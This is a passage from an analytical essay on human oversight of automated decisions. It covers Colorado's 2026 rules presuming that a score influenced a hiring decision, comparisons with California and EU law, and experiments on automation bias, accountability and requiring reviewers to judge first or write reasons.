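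Article 26 of the Act is closer to Detroit's rule. It bars police who search recorded images from taking a decision that harms someone legally if the decision is based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" leaves the same gap that Detroit had in 2019, because a line-up built from the match is, on its face, additional evidence. A court could close this gap by refusing to count evidence that would also point to an innocent lookalike.

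Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including biometric identification and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A similar ban on decisions based solely on live facial recognition in public places has applied to police since February 2025.

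## Colorado's 2026 rules: presuming that the reviewer followed the machine

Eric Loomis had to prove that his judge relied improperly on a COMPAS score, and the judge could answer that he would have given the same sentence without it. Rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted on November 19, 2026, put the burden on the decision-maker instead. If an employer looked at an AI score when making a hiring decision, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision, and an employer that says otherwise has to produce evidence.

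An employer that fails to rebut the presumption must give the rejected applicant an explanation and, in many cases, have a person reconsider the decision, but it does not have to reverse it.

### What the Act requires

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. The new act drops both duties, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out, and most of what remains concerns individual decisions.

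Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. But according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department of Law thinks the Act does not apply to state and local governments, and organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt. That leaves out bail judges, police and most hospitals and health insurers.

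A company that uses a covered tool must tell people so beforehand, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision.

All these duties apply only if the tool's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that having a person make the final decision does not exempt a company from the Act.

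Some threshold of this kind is necessary, or a company would have to explain every program a manager had open while deciding. But whether a score affected the outcome depends on what the employer would have done without it, which nobody could check in Loomis's case. The applicant knows nothing about how the manager decided, while the employer can at least keep records. The Act lets the attorney general address this by writing presumptions into the rules.

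### The presumption from August to November

On August 11, 2026, the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two possible standards set out in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its impact was trifling or incidental. Under Standard 2, any factor would be de minimis unless it was substantial.

Suppose a lender gives an AI score 20% of the weight in its decision and a loan officer's analysis 80%. The score would count under Standard 1, since a factor is not trivial just because others mattered more. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that the officer's analysis played a significantly larger role. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find it easier to avoid being covered by the Act under Standard 2.

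Both standards presumed material influence when the same three conditions were met. The output had to concern the person in question, the decision-maker had to have reviewed it (or the company had to have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and the decision had to be consistent with it. The presumption therefore did not apply when a reviewer departed from the output.

The Department chose Standard 2 for its draft of October 6 and kept the agreement condition. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes that draft's example of a tool that scores employees for promotion. In it, the presumption applied even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and read their files.

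The adopted text appears to have dropped the condition about agreement. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes Rule 6.2 as presuming influence when the "Deployer", the company that uses the tool, looks at an output such as a score or rank before or during its decision. The quoted wording does not mention agreement, and neither does the summary in Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), which lists reviewing an output, using it to filter information, and using it to decide without meaningful human involvement.

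| Version | Must the decision agree with the output? | Evidence that could rebut the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| August, Standard 1 | Yes | A judgment recorded before seeing the output, not seeing it, deciding against it, or a fixed cut-off applied to everyone |
| August, Standard 2 | Yes | Independent review of substantial information that supports the decision, by someone with authority and expertise |
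| October draft | Yes | Independent review, fixed cut-offs, or other evidence from the time of the decision |
| Adopted in November | Apparently not | Independent review, enough time, authority, expertise, or a decision against the output |

Deciding against the output now helps a company rebut the presumption. That alone doesn't prove that the trigger has changed, because Standard 1 also listed disagreement as a rebuttal. The rebuttal was redundant there, since the presumption already required agreement. The explanation of the hiring example in Rule 6.3 is better evidence of a change. The presumption applies in that example because the manager saw the score while deciding, and this reason doesn't depend on whether she followed it.

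Suppose a tool ranks Ana first and Ben second, and a manager sees the ranking, interviews both and hires Ben. Under the October draft, the presumption that the manager followed the tool would arguably not have arisen for Ana, because the employer rejected her against the tool's advice. Under the adopted text, it arises as soon as the manager sees the ranking, and the employer has to point to the interviews and the disagreement with the tool. Ana probably gets no explanation under either version, but the employer needs a record under the adopted text.

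The new trigger is also easier to apply. It's hard to say whether hiring the second-ranked of 200 candidates is "consistent" with the ranking, but a log can record whether somebody opened the page.

### Two hiring managers

In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. Staney reports that the presumption applies but that she can probably rebut it, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has no such evidence.

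Employers can use several kinds of evidence:

- The person deciding independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had the expertise to understand what she was reviewing.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

Neither of the August lists included time, which may prove the most useful addition because software records it. If the log shows that a manager went through 200 applications in two hours, an average of 36 seconds each, a note saying that she considered every applicant's experience would not be very convincing. The official with sixty benefit claims would have the same difficulty, although her employer set the quota.

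The example is easier for employers than most real hiring, because the manager interviews everyone. Barnes & Thornburg describe a more common case, in which an employer receives several hundred applications, has a tool rank them and interviews mainly the people at the top. With 200 applicants and eight interviews, the employer may have good evidence of independent review for the eight. For the other 192 it has only the ranking, unless somebody also read their applications. The tool had the most influence over this group, and even excellent interview notes would not help the employer rebut the presumption for them.

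An employer can also treat the tool as covered, post the notice, send the explanations and offer reviews. It then never needs to prove that a manager used independent judgment. For a company that rejects hundreds of applicants, this may well be cheaper than documenting each decision. The rules therefore let employers choose between keeping evidence of independent judgment and answering to the applicant afterwards, and don't force anyone to give reasons for following a score when making the decision.

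The August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* also required a company explaining a decision afterwards to state the principal reasons specifically. The company could cite a credit score and length of employment, but not just "internal standards or policies." If a score was one of the reasons, the company had to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how the tool had influenced the decision would violate the rule.

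The burden falls on the employer, and the individual manager has no duty to the state. But employers will probably pass the burden down by telling managers to write notes whenever they open a score. A manager has to see the score before she knows whether she agrees with it, so these notes would include reasons for departing from scores as well as for following them.

### Business objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the main objection while the agreement condition was still in the draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the condition "conflates correlation with causation". On this argument, the rule "penalizes accuracy" because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the tool's conclusion would still fall under the presumption. Better tools and reviewers would agree more often, so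 employers would have to defend themselves more often.

The point about correlation is sound. Suppose a tool correctly judges 85% of applicants as suitable or unsuitable, and a careful manager who ignores it correctly judges 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 78% of applicants (both right on 76.5% and both wrong on 1.5%). A manager who copies the tool agrees with it every time. If half of all managers copy and half are careful, and we see one decision that matches the output, the chance that a copier made it rises only from 50% to 56%. (The accuracy figures are invented.)

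This does not make the presumption unfair. A presumption settles who has to produce evidence, and a careful manager has interview notes and work samples, while the applicant has only a rejection email. In the Post Office Horizon cases, sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted partly because they had to challenge the software's records without access to the evidence they needed.

Crenshaw wanted the Department to remove the agreement condition and use the rebuttal factors as the test: whether the reviewer had authority and understanding, looked at other information and could reject the result. If the Department has removed the condition, the Chamber got only half of this. The rule would no longer single out managers who agree with the tool, but it would also cover those who disagree, and the employer would still have to produce the evidence.

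At the public hearing on October 26, speakers disagreed about cases in which the output and an independent review lead to the same result. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some wanted a test of whether the company had relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption. Companies also asked what evidence would be enough. The adopted list is a partial answer, but it doesn't rank the items or specify how many are needed.

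The Chamber also asked the Department to exempt tools that only apply criteria people have set, such as an eligibility threshold, because they exercise no discretion. But such a tool can still decide a case using an incorrect record, as the Home Office's business rules can. In October, the Department partly granted the request and let companies rebut the presumption by showing that they consistently apply a hard cut-off. For example, if a college has always rejected applicants with grades below a published minimum, an AI score doesn't affect its rejection of an applicant below that minimum.

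### Hiding the score

If looking at a score triggers the presumption, an employer might stop managers from looking. Standard 1 would have given employers an explicit incentive to do this, because they could have relied on proof that the decision-maker never viewed the output.

The adopted rules make it harder to avoid the presumption by keeping the output from the person who decides. The August version covered outputs that the "decision-maker" reviewed, while the adopted version refers to the "Deployer", meaning the whole company. The presumption would therefore seem to apply when a recruiter reads the scores and passes five names to a manager who never sees them. On Barnes & Thornburg's reading, using the output to filter or narrow the information considered also triggers the presumption. An employer avoids it only if the score plays no part in the decision, which would leave little reason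 to buy the tool.

It could still use the score as a check if the manager recorded her decision first and somebody compared it with the score afterwards. Experiments have tested this order. The wording "before or during" seems to permit it as long as the decision is final. If the manager sees the score and reopens the case, she has reviewed the score during the process.

Vendors may be more tempted to avoid the rules by replacing scores with summaries. The Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review, so a vendor could drop the "82 out of 100" and supply a paragraph on each applicant instead. The August draft addressed part of this problem by counting any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference. A summary that called an applicant a weak communicator would therefore still count, but one that left out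 her best job would contain no opinion. The manager would find that summary's influence harder to detect than a score's because, like a British asylum official reading an interview summary, the manager cannot notice what it omits.

### Departing to create evidence

Because a decision against the tool's output counts as evidence of independence, an employer might tell managers to overrule the tool now and then. This won't help the employer defend its other decisions if the attorney general counts a departure only for the applicant it concerns. But if the attorney general also accepts an overall departure rate as evidence, a few token departures could help defend hundreds of other decisions.

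Those departures would make a company's decisions worse than if it had followed the tool every time. If the tool is right 90% of the time and the company overrules it in 50 cases picked at random, about 45 of the 50 departures will be mistakes, even though the departure rate would look respectable.

The evidence is also oddly skewed toward rejections, because a company owes an explanation only when the decision goes against the applicant. If it hires someone whom the tool scored poorly, she has no complaint and the company has nothing to rebut. The departures that supply useful evidence are therefore rejections of people whom the tool scored well, so the rule, taken literally, gives an employer a little help for turning away strong candidates.

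Few employers are likely to choose a weaker candidate in a final hiring decision just to avoid sending a letter of explanation, because a bad hire costs far more than the letter. The temptation is greater at the first screening, where each decision costs almost nothing and the company sends rejections in bulk. The attorney general could remove most of this temptation by giving weight to a departure from the system's score only when the file contains a reason for it, such as a work sample that contradicted the score.

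### Review after a rejection

Once the Act applies, a rejected person can ask for "meaningful human review", which the Act defines in more detail than English law does its similar phrase. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand how the tool produced its output, and she must not "default to the system output".

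The company can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, but it must justify the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review (2026). Relevant factors include harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified reviewers. The August draft added a presumption that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. In its example, a landlord who would not renew a tenant's lease could have refused a review only by showing that it was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. A job applicant might have found it harder to invoke that presumption, though the employer would still have had to justify a refusal.

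The company must confirm a review request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and the adopted rules bar AI from assisting with it. If an employer rejects someone on March 1, that person might get the explanation on March 31, ask for a review on April 5 and hear the result on May 20. By then someone else will often have the job. The August draft's remedy was for companies to suspend the adverse decision during the review "where possible", which is easier for a landlord than for an employer with a vacancy to fill.

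The same draft included protections for reviewers against the kind of pressure that naviHealth's case managers described. Where feasible, the reviewer was to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The draft barred upper management from steering her and required the company to protect her from retaliation. She also had to write down why she had approved, modified or overridden the output. The draft therefore required reasons both for following the system and for departing from it, but only in the second decision, and only when the applicant asked for that review.

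One of the draft's examples shows how little a review could involve. A shop's software rejects a customer's application for the shop's credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal. Nobody has to ask whether the threshold was sensible for this customer. Robodebt's software would also have passed a check that it worked properly.

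Another sentence in the draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. This raises the problem of token departures again, because a company could point to one reversal in twenty rejections, but a careful reviewer who rightly confirmed all twenty would have none to show. At the October hearing, speakers argued over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the result. Quality is the better measure, since a company that makes few mistakes should reverse few decisions.

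### The xAI lawsuit and enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so rejected applicants cannot sue under it. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), but through 2030 the attorney general must generally first give a company notice and 60 days to fix the problem.

For now the attorney general cannot enforce it either. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law. The federal court put enforcement on hold at the joint request of xAI and the state. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction against the new Act, and that the attorney general must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Counting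 from November 19, xAI has until December 17, though it may decide not to file.

The rules also need a formal opinion from the attorney general, and they become final 20 days after publication. The hold does not change the Act's start date. An employer that rejects someone in January will have to send the explanation, even though nobody can yet penalise it for failing to. The Chamber had asked for at least twelve months to prepare. The Department offered only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which, as Crenshaw complained, does not bind it.

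There is no evidence yet of how the presumption affects decisions. Colorado companies must keep records for at least three years, and these could eventually show whether managers who have to prove their independence spend longer on applications or only write more notes.

### California's threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, but they set a much higher threshold. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they cover a tool only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

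The manager who interviews everyone and looks at their scores would therefore be outside California's rules, provided she understands the scores and can depart from them. Colorado starts by presuming that the score influenced her. The two states' rules differ less once she presents her evidence, because Colorado's rebuttal list largely matches California's definition. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) made this comparison about the October draft and named the presumption as an important difference.

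The two tests can still give different answers for a manager who reads everything and then uses the score to choose between two close candidates. California's rules do not apply because she was plainly involved in the decision, but Colorado's Act may apply because the score changed who got the job.

A business that meets California's threshold usually has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. There is an exception for some hiring tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

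### SCHUFA and "draws strongly"

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, much as British law did before the 2025 Act. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must also provide safeguards, which usually include human intervention on request.

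A narrow reading of "solely" would exempt any decision that involves a human. The EU Court of Justice rejected that reading for credit scores in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her the number and a general outline, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

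The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal, because the agency that produced the score could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen.

The court did not define "strongly". It relied on the referring German court's account, in which banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. This pattern is far better evidence of reliance than one matching decision. In the earlier example, a careful manager who ignored the tool would agree with it on 78% of applicants, so she would almost never agree with it on 98 out of 100. That much agreement would be less surprising if the tool were more accurate, so interpreting even a pattern requires some estimate of how often the tool is right.

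| | A manager who interviews everyone and sees the scores | A manager who hires the top name without looking further | What follows if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut it | Covered | An explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| EU | Probably not covered | Probably covered | A ban unless an exception applies, usually with a right to human intervention |
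| California | Not covered if she understands the scores and can depart from them | Covered | Notice, access to information, and usually an opt-out or appeal |

The "draws strongly" test seems to fall between the two American thresholds. A bank's score can meet it even if an employee signs the refusal, but a score that only tipped a close case probably would not. The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, but it contains no presumption that a lender relied on a score it saw. A low threshold like Colorado's is easier to defend when a company can comply with a notice, a letter and a second review. If the law banned the decision instead, it would be hard to justify presuming that a score influenced a reviewer who had only glanced at it.

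## Experiments on making people answer for following a machine

There is no evidence yet on how Colorado's presumption works in practice, but psychologists have been testing since the 1990s whether people check a machine's output more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Later experiments had people judge a case before seeing the machine's advice, or write down their reasons.

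### Accountability in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early work used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a version with 80 students. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when the plane passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

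The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid. They also followed 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the instruments. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

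On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Because they already underestimated it, telling them to trust it less would not have corrected their error.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar task and told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their responses, made fewer errors of omission and commission than students with no such duty. Answering for other parts of the task, such as speed or keeping the target centred, did not reduce these errors, which makes sense because a student worried about the target has a reason to watch it and leave the gauges to the aid. NaviHealth's case managers likewise answered for days of care, which gave them no reason to look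 for patients whom the prediction did not fit.

Professional pilots responded differently in an experiment published in 1998. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft and found no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Careful people may simply feel more accountable, so this does not prove that feeling accountable made the pilots careful. Pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's demand may add little. The same could be true of judges and doctors.

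Two smaller studies had results similar to those of the student experiments, though neither is strong evidence. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not when they were accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. People who think nobody is recording a game may just stop trying, which would produce a difference even if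 accountability had no effect.

Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision seems to have less effect than making them explain it. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring decisions, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision. Telling participants about their responsibility did not make them check the system's output more thoroughly, but telling them about the system's errors did. Participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants. A notice that the official remains responsible for the decision, which is roughly the Home Office's position on IPIC, resembles the information that did not increase checking.

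### Answering for the outcome or for the process

People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). If the housing official opens an investigation and finds nothing, that counts against her under outcome accountability, even if her grounds were good. Under process accountability, she has to explain what she read and why it justified an investigation, whatever she later found.

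An outcome audit can miss a reviewer who never reads the file. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, so a reviewer who always clicks "accept" is too, and a careful colleague is right 93% of the time. In a sample of 50 decisions, chance typically moves each rate by about 4 percentage points, so the audit could easily rank the careless reviewer higher. Asking both reviewers what the file contained would show within a few minutes who had read it. But a reviewer can learn to describe a process she did not follow, a problem an outcome audit avoids because it checks only her results.

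Psychologists long favoured process accountability. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that it generally produces better judgment than outcome accountability. They also found, as Wilkins reports, that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience wants to hear, because otherwise they can simply say it. An official whose manager wants the system followed knows what the manager wants to hear, as did a case manager with a 1% target.

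In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for reasoning were better at sharing knowledge others could use.

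The forecasters found out whether they had been right, which probably explains much of this. People who answer for an outcome that eventually becomes known can learn which methods work, including some that no official procedure recommends. The cockpit students who improved also answered for results, in a task where reading the gauges always gave the right answer. Outcome accountability is a poor fit for bail, because a judge who answers only for visible mistakes can avoid them by jailing more people.

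None of these studies compares the two kinds of accountability for people who receive AI advice. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* tested both kinds on moral judgments about other people and found no significant benefit from either. Evidently, neither kind reliably reduces bias.

### Judging a case before seeing the advice

A designer can also make people commit to a judgment before they see the system's output, which is the usual method of "cognitive forcing". The idea came from medicine, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. For each meal they were shown, the 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar taste. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it.

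When the AI was wrong, people who made their own decision before seeing its suggestion did better than those who saw the suggestion at once, though they still followed some bad advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes the drawback that people preferred and trusted the designs that did not force them to think. An office that lets its staff choose the software will probably end up with one of these designs.

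Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the same idea on a task closer to a court's. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there can confirm or change its assessment, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. The table shows the share of each group whose answer matched the witness statements in the third case.

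| Step | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving their own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's wrong rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged far better than those who had. But once they saw it, many abandoned a correct answer. The groups then differed by 9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Few participants adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 with the AI's, and the other 32 with "medium". The bad advice mostly made people hedge, which can still do harm in a bail court because a medium rating has consequences of its own.

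Agudo and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with 260 people, nine cases and no ambiguous witness statements. When all the evidence suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average. Those who saw the rating first put it at 28. Wrong advice can therefore shift people's judgment even in an easy case, and even after it is no longer on the screen.

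When the AI was right in the first experiment, 63% of those who had seen its rating judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged without it. A rule that withholds advice until people have decided loses this benefit unless they can revise their answer afterwards, and if they can, bad advice can mislead them at that point. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then change it. Judging first can therefore improve accuracy overall even if it does not protect against the worst advice.

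### Physicians and an AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing in people using an AI that gradually broke down. The 48 participants listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half classified the recording themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

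The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the sound wave shown also came from a different recording than the one played, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Physicians who judged first did no better overall, and in the last block they did worse than the others, at 52% against 65%. In that block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer meant that a physician had followed the AI. The group that judged first therefore still followed it 48% of the time.

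The evidence that judging first did not help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt. The gap between the two groups in the last block was little more than one recording in ten, and individual scores varied widely. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, the gap was about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test that did reach significance compared how the two groups changed across all four blocks.

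The participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so they could still hear the murmurs. They lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the AI, which was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a physician judges 75% of recordings correctly on her own (an invented figure) and believes that the AI judges about 96% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should disagree on 27% of recordings, and the AI should be right in about 89% of those disagreements. Given her belief, she should defer to it nearly every time they disagree.

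The number of disagreements should have changed her mind. She would have expected about three in every ten recordings, but in the last block there would have been seven or eight. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did so when asked directly. A hospital that stored physicians' first judgments could count the disagreements and notice the fault even if no physician did. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to monitor systems for such changes, instead of leaving the job to a doctor under time pressure.

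The trial has other limits. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. They worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine and little information beyond the patient's age group and sex. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order and much faster than a real fault might develop. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so the researchers could not separate their effect from that of the AI's errors. However, the accuracy of the first judgments stayed steady, which suggests that the pictures alone did little harm.

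Neither group had to explain anything, even when a physician changed a correct answer to match the AI. The trial therefore tests the order of the steps and not accountability. Requiring a written reason for such a change would be a natural addition, but neither this trial nor Agudo and colleagues' experiments included it.

### Written reasons for accepting and rejecting

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, required students in a data science course at an American university to give reasons. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1, a language model, then produced eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one proposed an irrelevant data source, one misinterpreted possible results, and one recommended a structure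 that did not suit a proposal.

The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and 64 also had to write a brief reason for every acceptance or rejection.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required for both choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

The small rise for sound suggestions may be due to chance, but the fall for flawed suggestions is clear and appeared for all four types of flaw. Students who wrote reasons made an average of about 5.8 good decisions out of eight, compared with 4.6 for students who did not.

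The simple model of the housing official cannot explain this result, because in that model requiring reasons for both choices had the same effect as requiring them for neither. Students put in about the same effort whichever way they decided, so writing must have changed what at least some of them thought of the suggestions. The result also differs from that of Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, where requiring extra work only for corrections discouraged both good and bad ones.

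Students answered anonymously, so they had no reason to fear that a teacher would hold a bad answer against them. The activity is therefore useful evidence about the effect of writing reasons down, but not about what happens when a supervisor reads them or when a poor reason has consequences. Students also knew they would discuss the exercise in class afterwards, which may have made both groups more careful than an official who has already handled dozens of claims.

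Half of the suggestions in the experiment were bad, which makes the duty to give written reasons look more valuable than it would be with a good system. Suppose an office receives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If written reasons cut the acceptance of wrong ones by the same 24 percentage points, staff would write 1,000 explanations to avoid 12 errors. That may be worth the effort for deportations but not for routine letters.

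Asking people questions may achieve some of the same effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice. Reflective questions made users more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely to when it was wrong. Detailed explanations of the AI's reasoning, which users can read passively or ignore, did little to change how much they relied on it.

### The missing comparison

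Tao and colleagues required participants to give reasons both for accepting and for rejecting the machine's output, or for neither. None of the experiments described above compares a group that explains only acceptances with one that explains only rejections, the comparison that would be most relevant to the Home Office's form.

Experiments that required people to explain their answer whether or not they followed the machine do not settle what effect a duty to explain only one of those choices would have. A student who had to explain every answer could not avoid the work by changing hers, but an official who must explain only one choice can avoid it by making the other. Such a duty might make officials think, or it might just lead them to choose the option that needs no explanation.

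Researchers could test how requiring explanations affects decisions by giving experienced benefits officials old claims whose right answers are known, along with a system's recommendations. They would randomly assign each official to give reasons only when rejecting a recommendation, only when following one, always or never, and keep everything else on the screen the same. They would plant errors in the recommendations at a realistic rate, count the wrong ones that officials followed and the right ones they rejected, and record which documents each official opened. A fifth group would decide without recommendations, to show how well officials do alone.

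If writing a reason is only a chore, officials who explain every decision should do about as well as those who explain none. Requiring reasons only for following the system, or only for departing from it, should then mainly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other: following the system when it is wrong, or departing from it when it is right. If writing a reason prompts officials to look at the file again, both kinds of error should fall when they must explain both choices. The log of opened documents would help show whether they looked again.

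Such a study would need to be fairly large, because good systems make few mistakes. Suppose each official handles 100 claims and the system is wrong about five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55% in how often officials accept wrong recommendations, the researchers would need about 370 wrong recommendations per group, or about 75 officials in each. They would need more in practice because one official's decisions tend to resemble each other. The study should also last for weeks, because the effect of Kentucky's bail law faded and, as Wilkins points out, nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

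Researchers could also usefully vary who reads the reasons. Some officials could know that a supervisor will discuss a random sample with them, and others that their reasons will go into a file that nobody opens, as ICE's worksheets did. The cockpit experiments suggest that this could matter as much as which button triggers the form.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Tao and colleagues found that students most often justified accepting flawed suggestions with vague endorsements such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good, without asking whether this evidence existed. Some repeated the benefits described in the AI's output. Reasons for rejecting suggestions could be just as weak, and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

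The reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions seem to have been written after the decision, just to fill a box. But students who thought hard about a flawed suggestion were more likely to reject it, so these reasons come disproportionately from students who hadn't thought hard. Having to give reasons may still have helped the others. When the suggestion misinterpreted results, most students who rejected it correctly identified the error in its logic.

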